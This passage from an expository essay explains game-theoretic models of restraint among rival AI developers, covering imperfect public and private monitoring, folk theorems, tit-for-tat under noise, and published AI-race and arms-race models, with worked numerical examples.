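The last column assumes that developers discount the future only because the race may end. The required patience rises steeply because a rarer punishment must be much harsher. For AI developers who expect the race to end within a year or two, even pairing the reports requires too much patience.

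The observer must also keep the first report secret until the second is ready. Otherwise, a developer that learned the first report was good would know that no punishment could follow this pair, and would race in the second month.

For the same reason, rivals in a short race may prefer prompt information to accurate information. At a monthly δ of 0.8, the noisy monthly report sustains restraint worth 2.5. A perfectly accurate report that arrives three months later cannot sustain full restraint, which requires a δ of at least 0.84. Above 0.84, the late report is better because it supports the full payoff of 3.

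### Good news and bad news

In the model of Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, information arrives as separate events at random times. Bad news is an event that becomes more frequent when somebody deviates, such as a leak about a secret training run. Good news is an event that becomes more frequent when everyone cooperates, such as the completion of a joint safety project. Rivals can punish when bad news arrives, but if their signal is good news, they can punish only when none has arrived.

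Bad news remains useful however often the rivals move. Suppose that leaks, including false ones, appear on average every ten months under restraint and every two months after a deviation. Whether the rivals move monthly, daily or hourly, a leak in any given period is about five times as likely after a deviation, so patient developers lose about 0.5 from false alarms in each case.

Short periods severely undermine restraint when the shared signal is good news. Suppose good news arrives once a month on average under restraint, but only once every five months if one developer races. The developers fix their pace for a whole period, then race if no good news has arrived by the end.

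| Length of period | Chance of no good news under restraint | Chance after a deviation | Best payoff for patient developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | 14% | 67% | 2.49 |
| One month | 37% | 82% | 1.37 |
| One week | 78% | 95% | no better than racing |

A week without signs of compliance is very weak evidence of cheating, because it is nearly as likely when both sides show restraint as when one cheats. An agreement that relies on such signs therefore needs long intervals between decisions, while one that relies on signs of cheating can allow quick responses.

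### When rivals can react at once

Much information does not arrive as separate events but as a fluctuating number, such as a market price. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, studied two firms that sell the same product and see only its price, which depends on their total output and on random shocks. They proved that the firms cannot earn more than ordinary competitive profits if three conditions hold:

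- Noisy information arrives continuously, without sudden events.
- The firms can respond to it very quickly.
- The signal depends only on total output, so it does not show who overproduced.

In one numerical example, the firms discount profits at 10% a year, and full collusion would raise profits 12.5% above the competitive level. If the firms can change their output 100 times a year, collusion raises profits by at most 1.5%.

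The reason is that false alarms do not become rare fast enough as periods get shorter. When a period is 100 times shorter, a firm gains 100 times less by overproducing in it, and the threat needed to deter it shrinks in proportion. But the price over such a short period is mostly noise, so the probability of a false alarm falls by not much more than a factor of ten. Price wars then become far too frequent for the profits they protect, even when a few months of prices would make it obvious whether the firms were colluding.

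The firms cannot solve the problem by agreeing to judge each other on average prices over a longer period. A firm that saw high prices early in the period would know that a price war had become unlikely, and would produce more for the rest of the period. If early prices were low, it would expect its rival to help raise the average by cutting output. Both effects make overproducing early more attractive.

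Payments between the firms do not help either, because a payment that deters one firm from overproducing rewards the other for doing so. Sannikov and Skrzypacz cite a 1986 result by Radner, Myerson and Maskin that partners who see only whether a joint project succeeds can fall well short of full cooperation, however patient they are. Payments can work, however, if each firm's capacity equals the monopoly output. The firms can then alternate, with one producing at capacity while the other produces nothing and receives the profit. Because the producing firm is already at capacity, the payments cannot lead it to overproduce.

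The remedies are to collect data on each firm separately, to delay information or to make quick responses impossible. The cartel in lysine, an animal-feed additive, first tried and failed to police itself with a target price. Its members then had a trade association collect each company's sales every month, and a company that sold too much had to buy from those that had sold too little. Firms would have to make any limit on quick responses verifiable, because if each could secretly choose how often to adjust its output, it would do so as often as possible and collusion would collapse.

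The first and third conditions would hold for AI developers who could see only a shared indicator, such as the total electricity used by data centers. The second is less likely to hold, since a developer needs time to start a large training run. News of leaks and incidents also arrives suddenly, so the impossibility result probably applies only in part to AI development.

### How much information patience needs

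Classical folk theorems hold the quality of the signal fixed and let patience grow. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, asked how much of each is necessary when both can vary. They proved that in any equilibrium

deviation gain ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance].

The deviation gain is what a player would gain in an average period by deviating. Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the odds of the signals. For a report that is either good or bad, it equals (q − p)²/[p(1 − p)]. This is 1.78 when p is 10% and q is 50%, but only 0.33 if p is 25% instead. Payoff variance is how much the player's payoff varies during play. It appears in the formula because a signal deters deviation only if future payoffs depend on it.

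The bound holds whichever signals each player sees, including when each sees only its own. Players can make a threat very strong at one moment by making much of the future depend on what happens then, but this weakens the threats at other moments. Sugaya and Wolitzky therefore bound the average strength of the incentives over the whole game.

Cooperation is impossible if detectability is much smaller than 1 − δ. If it is much larger, patient players can sustain almost any outcome that is better for all of them than the one-period equilibrium. This second result requires separate public signals about each player, none of which may be too rare.

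In one example, a prisoner's dilemma, players earn 1 each from cooperating and nothing from mutual defection. A public signal about each player's move is correct 51% of the time. At a discount factor δ of 0.99, no equilibrium gives the players more than 0.5 on average. At 0.999, the upper limit is 0.87. When players move very often, coming within 10% of full cooperation requires detectability of at least twice 1 − δ, while about 340 times 1 − δ is known to be enough.

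How much restraint developers can sustain depends on the ratio of detectability to 1 − δ, and moving more often does not improve that ratio. If they decide weekly instead of monthly, 1 − δ becomes about four times smaller, but each week brings only about a quarter as much information as a month does. To sustain more restraint, they need better information per month or a race that is likely to last longer.

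Restraint among more competitors also requires more information. In *Repeated Games with Many Players* (2026), Sugaya and Wolitzky show that when each player's conduct is subject to independent noise, cooperation is impossible if information per player is much smaller than the discount rate. A signal that is just good enough for two developers may therefore be far too weak for ten.

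## When each side has its own unclear picture of the other

Rivals who see the same unclear signal can at least agree on when to punish. But two AI developers may have no observer who reports to both. Each then relies on its own sources, such as new recruits and industry gossip, and does not know what the other has heard.

Suppose each developer gets a private monthly report on its rival. As before, p is the chance of a bad report if the rival showed restraint, and q is the chance if it raced, but errors in the two reports are now independent.

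### Why the trigger strategy fails

Suppose reports are very accurate, with p at 1% and q at 99%, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. Both developers plan to show restraint until they get a bad report and then race forever. After the first month, one of them gets a bad report. It knows the report must be wrong, because the strategy requires the rival to begin with restraint. It also knows that the rival has almost certainly received a good report and plans to keep showing restraint. The developer will average about 2.7 a month from then on if it ignores the report and keeps showing restraint, but about 1.4 if it starts to race, because the rival will soon notice.

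A developer that expects its rival to hold back in the first month will take a bad private report for a false alarm and ignore it. But if neither developer acts on the first month's reports, racing that month goes unpunished, so both will race. The same reasoning applies to the second month, and so on. Developers who share a report also know that a bad one is a false alarm, but each punishes because it expects the other to, which neither has reason to expect when reports are private.

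Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, proves a version of this for any error rate above zero. If errors are independent and each player always has a single best move, both players race in the first period. Jehiel and Samuelson (2023), in *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation*, note that the trigger strategy has no counterpart under private monitoring, however precise the signals. Letting players randomize does not make the strategy work if they are very patient. Compte (2002), in *On failing to cooperate when monitoring is private*, studied a prisoner's dilemma in which patient players who never return to restraint once they start racing earn little more than they would from permanent racing.

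The problem is much milder if the two developers nearly always see the same thing, for example because both read the same press reports and only occasionally misread them. A developer that gets bad news can then expect that its rival has the same news and is about to punish. Mailath and Morris (2006) showed that strategies designed for shared signals still work when the signals differ slightly, provided that players look back only a fixed number of periods and strictly prefer the move the strategy prescribes.

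### Comparing notes

Rivals can also tell each other what they saw. In 1998 Compte, and separately Kandori and Matsushima, proved folk theorems for players who monitor privately but can exchange public messages. The messages create a common record that players can base punishments on.

The difficulty is that players may lie in their reports, since nobody can check what another player saw. The usual solution is to ensure that a player neither gains nor loses by its own report. Suppose p is 10% and q is 50%, as in the main example for shared reports, where a bad report had to lower a developer's payoff by 5. If developer A gives a bad report on developer B, the 5 that B loses cannot go to A, or A would always give bad reports. With only two developers, nobody can receive the penalty, and each developer again averages 2.5. With a third developer, the 5 can go from B to C, so nothing is lost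 and all three average the full 3.

Two developers can reduce the loss by comparing notes less often, just as an observer can by releasing reports in pairs. Both 1998 papers used delays of this kind. Sugaya (2012) later showed in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* that patient players who can exchange messages can sustain almost any outcome that is better for all of them than the one-period equilibrium. The main requirement is that each player's different moves lead to different patterns in what the others see.

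### Leaving the rival indifferent

Competitors may be unable or unwilling to talk. Without messages, one remedy is for each developer to race from the start with some small probability, so that a bad report about a rival is real evidence that it is racing. If a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is a permanent racer, one bad report that is 99% accurate raises this to 92%, and punishment makes sense. Equilibria of this kind exist, but the developers must keep track of what each believes about the other, and Wolitzky describes the constructions as delicate.

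A different approach makes those beliefs irrelevant. Piccione (2002), in *The repeated prisoner's dilemma with imperfect private monitoring*, and Ely and Välimäki (1999), in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, whose final version appeared in 2002, found strategies that leave the rival indifferent between restraint and racing at every moment. With p at 10%, q at 50% and δ at 0.96, each developer can do this as follows:

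- While showing restraint, it continues after a good report. After a bad report, it switches to racing with a probability of 83%.
- While racing, it continues after a bad report. After a good report, it returns to restraint with a probability of 42%.

If the developer is showing restraint, its rival gains 2 by racing but loses as much, on average, because the developer becomes more likely to switch to racing. If the developer is racing, its rival gains 1 by racing too, but loses as much, on average, by delaying the developer's return to restraint. The rival therefore has no reason to depart from the same strategy, whatever it thinks the developer has seen. If both begin with restraint, each averages 2.5, which is also the most that joint punishment can achieve with a shared report. But this method needs a δ of at least 0.95, compared with 0.77 for the shared report. With reports that are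 99% accurate, restraint is worth 2.98 and a δ of 0.51 is enough.

Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004) found in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* that the prisoner's dilemma suits this method unusually well. A player can hold its rival's payoff to at most 1 by racing, whatever the rival does, and can guarantee the rival at least 3 by showing restraint. In most other games, such strategies cannot support all the payoffs that a folk theorem covers, but they can still support mutual restraint in the stag hunt that Ely and colleagues examined.

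The main objection is that indifferent players have little reason to follow the strategy. A developer that gets a bad report punishes its rival even though it gains nothing by doing so and learns nothing from the report. Wolitzky points out that any small private reason to prefer one move would presumably determine the developer's choice instead.

The indifference also depends on knowing δ exactly. If a developer facing the probabilities of 83% and 42% has a δ of 0.97, it strictly prefers restraint and will ignore every bad report, which leaves its rival free to race. If its δ is 0.95, it will race. Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) proved in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* that if private signals are independent, no strategy avoids this problem, because permanent racing is the only equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma that works for all sufficiently high values of δ at once.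 This is a serious problem for AI developers because δ depends on when the race will end, which nobody knows.

### Long reviews

The method of indifference originally required nearly perfect signals. Matsushima (2004), in *Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, removed this requirement for the prisoner's dilemma with independent errors. Each player makes the same move throughout a long review phase while collecting signals, then decides whether to switch. The rules make racing for the whole phase the most tempting deviation, and over enough months players can detect it even from poor signals.

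When private signals are independent, a developer cannot learn anything from its own reports about what its rival has seen. The players therefore do not need to hide early results from each other, whereas a shared observer hides them by releasing reports in batches.

When errors are correlated, a player can partly guess how its review is going. Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, overcame this problem and proved a general folk theorem for two players who exchange no messages, as long as each can receive enough different signals. The theorem covers only very patient players, and a short race could end before a long review is complete.

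Jehiel and Samuelson suggest a simpler explanation, that people may cooperate because they misunderstand their rivals. In their model, players learn from a record of earlier games that contains the moves but not the private signals. They sort past situations by whether anyone had already defected, and see that cooperation was rarer after a defection. Each player concludes that its own defection would make the rival less cooperative, even though the rival may not notice it. This mistaken belief can sustain cooperation.

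### What no private signals can achieve

Players can sometimes do better with unclear private signals than with a clear view of each other's moves. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2017), in *Bounding equilibrium payoffs in repeated games with private monitoring*, give an example with very impatient players. One player will cooperate only if it is rewarded in the next period at the other's expense. If the second player sees the cooperation, it knows the loss is coming and avoids it. If its signal is unclear, it thinks the loss is only 50% likely and goes along. The players can then earn more in total than they could if each saw every move, even if a mediator also advised each of them in private.

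Private signals lose this advantage if two players are patient enough that the threat of the worst punishment would deter any deviation, and they then cannot beat exact information combined with a mediator. With the example payoffs, that means a δ above 0.5.

For less patient players, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Bounding Payoffs in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, derive limits that hold for every possible set of signals. With the example payoffs they are as follows:

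| Discount factor (δ) | Most that each of two equal rivals can average |
|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 1.00 (permanent racing) |
| 0.30 | 2.56 |
| 0.40 | 2.71 |
| 0.50 or more | 3.00 (full restraint) |

These are upper limits that actual equilibria may not reach. The threshold for permanent full restraint therefore stays at 0.5, no matter how the rivals arrange what each of them sees.

Dividing information cleverly among the players also cannot make up for having too little of it. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved their bound on deviation gains by imagining that a neutral mediator receives all the signals and the players receive only private advice on what to do. Players can sustain anything in this way that they could sustain with signals of their own, so if the signals are too weak to sustain restraint with a mediator, they are also too weak without one.

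### Tit-for-tat when moves are misread

These equilibria demand a lot of calculation. Tit-for-tat is much simpler: a player starts with restraint and then copies what it saw its rival do in the previous period. It works well if both see correctly, but a single mistake can start a feud. Suppose that A mistakes B's restraint in month 1 for racing:

| Month | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | restraint | restraint (A sees racing) |
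| 2 | races | restraint |
| 3 | restraint | races |
| 4 | races | restraint |

Each developer punishes the other for the last punishment until one of them makes another mistake. That mistake is as likely to start mutual racing as it is to restore mutual restraint. Bendor (1987, *In Good Times and Bad*) found that when players reciprocate, random errors in what they see of each other can set off feuds that nobody intended.

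If developers misread restraint as racing as often as they misread racing as restraint, the pair eventually spends a quarter of its time in each of four situations: mutual restraint, mutual racing, A racing alone and B racing alone. Each developer then shows restraint half the time and has an average payoff of 2.25. The error rate affects only how fast this happens. If 1% of moves are misread, the chance that a developer shows restraint falls from 100% to 75% in about three years.

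The figure of one half depends on the two kinds of error being equally common. When p is 10% and q is 50%, racing is often mistaken for restraint, so feuds end sooner. Two tit-for-tat players would show restraint 83% of the time and average a payoff of 2.8. But a developer could average 3 by always racing against a tit-for-tat rival, so neither has good reason to play tit-for-tat.

### Generosity and contrition

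Generous tit-for-tat ends feuds by sometimes forgiving. After seeing its rival race, the player shows restraint anyway with probability f. Forgiveness must not make racing profitable, which sets two limits for patient players when errors are rare:

- Racing for one month gains T − R = 2. In the next month the rival retaliates with probability 1 − f, which costs R − S = 3. The gain is not worth it if 3(1 − f) ≥ 2, so f can be at most 1/3.
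- Racing for ever earns 5 when the rival forgives and 1 when it does not, an average of 1 + 4f. This is no more than 3 if f is at most 1/2.

The forgiveness rate f can be at most the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P), which is one third here. Less patient players must forgive less, and at a δ of 0.9 the limit is about 26%.

Even a little generosity helps a lot. If 1% of moves are misread, two players who forgive 10% of the time show restraint in 92% of months, and two who forgive a third of the time do so in 98%. The weakness is again that the players must know δ. Cavounidis and colleagues cite a 1988 proof by Kalai, Samet and Stanford that equilibria in which a player responds only to its rival's moves cannot sustain restraint in a prisoner's dilemma over a range of nearby discount factors. Generous tit-for-tat is therefore not a robust equilibrium, though it may still be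 a sensible habit.

Contrite tit-for-tat handles a player's own slips. If A races by accident, it accepts B's retaliation without responding in kind, and both return to restraint a month later. The strategy fails when B mistakes A's restraint for racing. A doesn't know that B thinks it raced, so B's retaliation looks unprovoked and A retaliates. Contrition could still help if B announced what it thought it saw before retaliating.

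Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared these remedies in computer tournaments where players sometimes made the wrong move by accident. Generous tit-for-tat was very effective against strategies that had not adapted to errors. Once the other strategies had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat did even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without inviting exploitation. Pavlov, which changes its move whenever its last payoff was low, was not reliable across opponents. Since the errors were in making moves rather than in seeing them, the result for contrition probably does not carry over to rivals who act as they intend but see each other poorly.

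### Arms races without negotiation

States choose how much to arm, and each usually has only an estimate of what the other has built. Downs and Rocke (1990), in *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control*, used game theory and simulations to study when a state can slow an arms race through its actions rather than negotiation. They concluded that this can work, but only within narrow limits, because a state may misjudge its rival's weapons and aims. A state that answers every apparent buildup may drive a race that neither side wants.

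A weaker response can limit the effects of a mistake. Suppose one state overestimates its rival's arsenal by 10 missiles. If each side fully matches any excess it sees, they will keep answering each other with 10 extra missiles indefinitely. If each matches only half, the responses shrink to 5, 2.5 and so on until the effect of the mistake dies out. But with half-matching, a rival that really does build 10 extra missiles faces only 5 in reply.

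## AI race models in which unsafe work may be found out

Most of the results so far apply to any rivals who watch each other's moves. Models of the AI race differ in what developers can see. In some, each developer knows how capable its rivals are, while in others, unsafe work may be discovered. Discovery usually supports restraint, because rivals can punish unsafe work that they see. Knowing how capable rivals are can make a race either safer or more dangerous.

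### Knowing how close a rival is

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that happens only once. Each team has a fixed level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is skill minus safety, wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to every team, and a working AI is worth 1 to the winner. Its value to a losing team depends on the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at 0.5 it is worth half as much as winning.

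Skill varies at random between zero and some maximum. The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| What each team knows | Skill up to 2, enmity 1 | Skill up to 0.5, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 78% |
| Both teams' skill | 42% | 67% |

In the middle column, teams that know nothing have no reason to cut corners on safety. A team that gives up 10 points of safety raises its chance of winning by about 5 points, but it also runs an extra 10% risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so it gains nothing overall.

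A team that knows only its own skill takes risks if that skill is low. The winner is reckless only if both teams have low skill, which is fairly rare. If both teams' skill is public, the danger comes from close races. A leader that is 0.2 ahead keeps a safety level of only 0.2, because a rival that dropped all its precautions would overtake a more careful leader. This leaves an 80% risk of disaster. A leader that is at least 1 ahead takes no risk.

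Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to this model, so the state with the higher score is more likely to win but not certain to. When rivals learn each other's capability, they cut fewer corners if they turn out to be far apart and more if they turn out to be close. Which effect is larger depends on how decisive a small lead is. In their main example, public knowledge of capability is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a lead of 0.1 gives a state more than about a 65% chance of winning. If luck matters too much for a lead to give that chance, even close rivals have little to gain from cutting corners.

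The effect of a wide gap between rivals can depend on how hostile they are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a laggard that is only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that a larger gap raises the risk in that model if enmity is high.

Their historical cases are suggestive at best. They attribute the American missile buildup of the late 1950s to a false belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. They classify this as a race with a large gap and private information, and the space race as one with a small gap and public information. But both races began with Soviet successes and boasts in October 1957, so such cases are easy to fit to the model afterwards.

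### Racing towards a shared danger

A developer may race even if it expects the technology to do it more harm than good. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When more firms race, each puts a larger share into speed. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

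For example, suppose AGI has a 20% chance of causing a disaster in which each of two firms loses 100, and is otherwise worth 20 to the winner. The expected value of winning is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 = −4, so each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm expects to lose 20 if it stays out while its rival builds AGI, and only 12 if it races with an even chance of winning. The race in this example is a stag hunt, because each firm would stay out if it were sure its rival would too.

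*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends this argument. If a catastrophe would hurt the winner and the loser equally, it cancels out when a player compares winning with losing, so even an enormous disaster does not deter racing. That holds only if somebody will build the technology in any case. If both players could prevent the disaster by holding back, its full harm counts in each player's decision.

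Information about conduct can help even in a one-off race, if it arrives before the rival chooses. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that can credibly commit to slower, safer development leads its competitors to slow down too.

The information must also cover the right conduct. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), each of N labs takes account of only one Nth of the danger it creates. An agreement to audit safety work can lower the risk, but if it leaves research speed unrestricted, each lab gains as much as before from speeding up. If all research is open, labs in the model slow down to the pace they would have agreed on, because no lab can get ahead by going faster and each bears all the extra danger from its own research. In practice, openness is less effective because labs publish late and keep some work private.

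### Safe and unsafe rounds

A race with many rounds lets developers respond to what their rivals do. In the model of Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *To regulate or not*, two developers work through a fixed number of steps towards a final prize. In each round, they also share a market worth 4 in proportion to their speed. Safe work costs 1 a round, and unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast. If unsafe work never comes to light, the developer on the left earns the following in each round:

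| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **Work safely** | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **Work unsafely** | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Two risks can make unsafe work less attractive. A developer that always works unsafely may suffer a disaster that wipes out all its earnings. Its unsafe work may also be found out in any round, in which case it earns nothing that round and a safe rival gets the whole market.

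Without either risk, the game is a deadlock, because both developers earn more if both work unsafely. If the race is long and unsafe work is never found out, the choice between always working safely and always working unsafely is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk of disaster is between 50% and 58%, and a stag hunt when it is between 58% and 70%.

Han and colleagues simulated a population in which developers tend to imitate whoever earns more, rather than working out what rational players would do. Some developers always work safely, some always work unsafely, and others use a conditional strategy, tit-for-tat with safe work as the restraint. One strategy beats another if it earns more, on average, against an even mix of the two.

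When the final prize is very distant, what developers earn from the market each round matters far more than the prize. A conditional developer that meets an unsafe one loses a little in the first round, then also works unsafely for the rest of the race. Against an even mix of conditional and unsafe developers, it earns an average of 1.5 a round (1 against its own kind and 2 against unsafe rivals). An unsafe developer earns 2 a round against either type, but only if it avoids a disaster. The conditional strategy therefore wins if the risk of disaster is above 25%. Always working safely wins only if the risk is at least 64%, because unsafe rivals exploit safe developers in every round.

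The paper's formulas give these thresholds for the distant race:

| Chance of being found out each round | Risk above which "always safe" beats "always unsafe" | Risk above which "conditional" beats "always unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64% | 25% |
| 20% | 46% | 24% |
| 40% | 18% | 20% |
| 50% | any risk | 17% |

Exposure helps developers that always work safely more than it helps conditional developers. Those that always work safely take over the market whenever an unsafe rival is caught, whereas a conditional developer that has switched to unsafe work may be caught too.

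The 25% figure overstates the advantage of the conditional strategy, because the model exempts a conditional developer from the risk of disaster even though it works unsafely for almost the whole race against an unsafe rival. In a variant where a disaster hits both developers, as it does in the models of Fudenberg and Koh, the threshold rises from 25% to 50% for conditional developers and from 64% to 74% for developers that always work safely, so reciprocity still helps, but by less.

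Retaliation comes too late when the prize is near, even if a rival learns of unsafe work just one round later. Suppose the prize is worth 10,000 and takes 100 safe rounds to reach. That is 100 a round, so the market of 4 hardly matters. Two safe developers share the prize, so each gets about 50 a round. An unsafe developer finishes in 67 rounds and takes the whole prize, which is worth 150 a round. A conditional rival starts copying it after the first round, but by then the rival is half a step behind and never catches up.

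In the near race, "conditional" and "always safe" therefore do equally badly, and each beats "always unsafe" only if the risk of disaster is above 78%. Yet all developers would be better off working safely once the risk passes 33%. With five teams instead of two, the 78% threshold rises to 94%, because one unsafe team is enough to take the prize. Being found out makes almost no difference, because an unsafe developer who is caught loses a round's market income but not the prize.

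An earlier version of the paper, *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (2019), concludes that reciprocity can keep a distant race safe even if unsafe work is hard to monitor. This conclusion applies only to monitoring by customers or regulators, because the model assumes that the conditional developer always sees its rival's last move correctly, even when the chance of being found out is zero. If rivals sometimes misread each other, tit-for-tat leads to the feuds described earlier. A delay in seeing the rival's moves matters less in a distant race, where ten unanswered rounds out of a million make almost no difference to the total payoff.

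*To regulate or not* recommends encouraging risk-taking in a distant race with a disaster risk between 25% and 50%, because safe work tends to spread there even though the developers would earn more if all worked unsafely. This advice needs care because it is based only on the developers' earnings and leaves out harm to anyone else. The paper's account of behavior has some support, since people in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, who built on this model, also responded to their rival's last move.

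### Sharing technology in return for restraint

Rivals that look ahead may be able to make a deal. In their draft *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) criticized the evolutionary approach for leaving out strategic choice, and modeled two states that decide in each period whether to do research. Research is costly, and it may produce a discovery, or a failure that harms both states. Each discovery brings some immediate benefit and may turn out to be "transformative AI", which ends the race. The winner then gains and the loser suffers in every later period.

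Under the deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. If the leader withholds its technology or the laggard resumes research, both return to racing permanently. This trigger strategy works only if each side expects to lose more from renewed racing than it would gain by cheating.

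Whether the leader and the laggard both prefer a deal depends on the size of the gap between them. In one of the draft's examples, the deal holds if the leader is two discoveries ahead. At a gap of one, the laggard has a good enough chance of winning that it would rather race. At three or more, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. A leader that was two ahead but believed it was three ahead would therefore refuse a deal that would have worked. Here, whether a deal is possible depends on what the rivals know about their relative positions, and they keep it going by using information about each other's conduct.

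If small advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up or accepts a deal, so the gap need not always be in a middle range. Higher stakes can also make a deal possible. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing in their example from 4 to 1 per period, no gap led to a deal, because the leader no longer feared a race enough to share anything.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race may fail where sharing technology works. Without sharing, the gap grows until the leader is so far ahead that it can stop paying. A laggard that expects this will resume racing while it still has a chance. The leader, expecting that, will stop paying even earlier, so the deal unravels by backward induction. Sharing technology avoids this by keeping the laggard close enough to remain a threat.

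Stafford and Trager also examined what happens when one side cannot see the other's conduct:

- **Hidden research.** The laggard can do research secretly while it continues to receive technology. The leader finds out only if a failure occurs or the laggard starts to use what it has learned. The deal can still hold if transformative AI is far off or failures are likely or costly. Secret research is then a poor bet for a laggard that is already getting discoveries free.
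- **Hidden discoveries.** The laggard cannot see whether the leader has discovered anything, so the leader must hand over one piece of knowledge on a fixed schedule. An unlucky leader may lose its lead and have nothing to give. The laggard cannot tell this from cheating, and the deal collapses although nobody broke it, much as Green and Porter's cartels fight price wars over weak demand.

These results come from numerical examples with two players, so they show that such deals are possible but not how common they would be. The draft's main historical parallel is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons gave up seeking them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Scholars disagree about whether the United States saw the treaty as this kind of bargain.

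### Warnings and promises

Developers may also have private information about the danger. This could matter even in a deadlock, because a convincing warning changes what developers want. In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, each of two labs has its own system for detecting an approaching risk. Each decides whether to begin a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

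A lab could exaggerate a danger to slow its rival down. If labs disclose only their most alarming evidence, rivals learn to discount it. Labs also fear losing their place in the race, so they require too high a level of risk before they act, and even strong warnings do not lead to joint action. A warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence itself. A lab far ahead may therefore be the first to see a danger but the least able to convince others of it.

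Another way to make a promise believable is to ensure that breaking it would hurt whoever made it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could assure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper concerns restraint in using a lead rather than in the pace of development, but promises to develop AI slowly face the same difficulties.

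Powerful AI may make a public commitment less credible by raising the gain from breaking it. If a government faces a penalty of 10 for breaking a commitment, the commitment is credible when breaking it gains 5, but not when AI raises the gain to 100. A government that intended to break its promise could make the same commitment and wait for the gain to rise. Intentions can also change, for example when a new government takes office, so even proof of good faith today may not reassure a rival about next year.

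Patell and Guest suggest that a state could instead make the feared action difficult or impossible, though some of the methods they discuss depend on technology that does not yet exist. Weaker assurances may be enough if rivals doubt that AI could give anyone such power. An advantage of promises about pace is that rivals can check them repeatedly while there is still time to respond, whereas a promise not to exploit a decisive lead is tested only once someone has that lead, when it may be too late to punish a breach.

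## Stopping for good when news travels slowly

In most of the models so far, rivals hold back because each can punish the other by racing. A firm that has ended its development for good can no longer do so. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find that two firms may still stop if each expects the other to follow. A firm that stops therefore needs its rival to learn that it has stopped, whereas rivals in a repeated game need to learn of each other's racing.

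### When both firms see everything at once

Both firms start at the same level of technology and advance at the same fixed speed until they stop. While either firm is advancing, there is a hazard λ of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. The hazard depends only on the leader's level, not on how close behind the other firm is. Once both have stopped, the risk is over, and they keep earning profits from what they have already built. It is as if disaster lay at some unknown level of technology and could strike only when a firm first reached it.

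Suppose the rival has already stopped. By continuing, a firm raises all its future profits at a rate α but risks losing them all at a rate λ. It therefore continues while α is greater than λ, and stops once λ reaches α. Its discount rate, r, does not affect this decision, because both the gain and the risk apply to all its future profits.

The point where λ catches up with α is a ceiling. If the firms see each other's stops immediately, neither goes past it in any equilibrium. The proof works backward:

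1. If only one firm is still active at the ceiling, it stops, because the risk of continuing is now at least as large as the gain.
2. If both are still active there, each knows that if it stops, the other will see this, become the only active firm and stop too.
3. A firm that carries on can do no better than it would if its rival stood still, and even then carrying on would be worse than stopping. So it stops.

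The argument extends to any number of firms, since each stop leaves a smaller group to which the same reasoning already applies.

The ceiling is higher than the firms would like. When they advance together, each erodes the other's profit at a rate β, so their profits grow at only α − β. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.25, both would be better off if they stopped together when the hazard reached 0.25, but they continue until it reaches 0.5. Neither firm can get both to stop earlier by stopping first. At a hazard of 0.3, for example, its rival would still gain by continuing, and the firm that stopped could not restart to punish it.

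Stronger rivalry raises the ceiling further. In one of the paper's examples, two firms share a market, and the hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. If each firm always gets half the market, both stop after about 1 unit of time, at a hazard of 0.3. If the more advanced firm takes a larger share, the ceiling can rise to about 3.5 units, with a hazard of 0.8.

The race also has a floor, which is how far a firm would go if its rival had never left the starting point. At least one firm always gets that far. Between the floor and the ceiling, one firm may stop early while the other goes somewhat further. Otherwise, they stop together at the ceiling.

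### When news of a stop takes time

Now suppose that news of a stop arrives at a random time, with a news rate of ω (a mean lag of 1/ω). The news is always true, but it does not include the date of the stop. A firm that has heard nothing cannot tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped and the news has not yet arrived.

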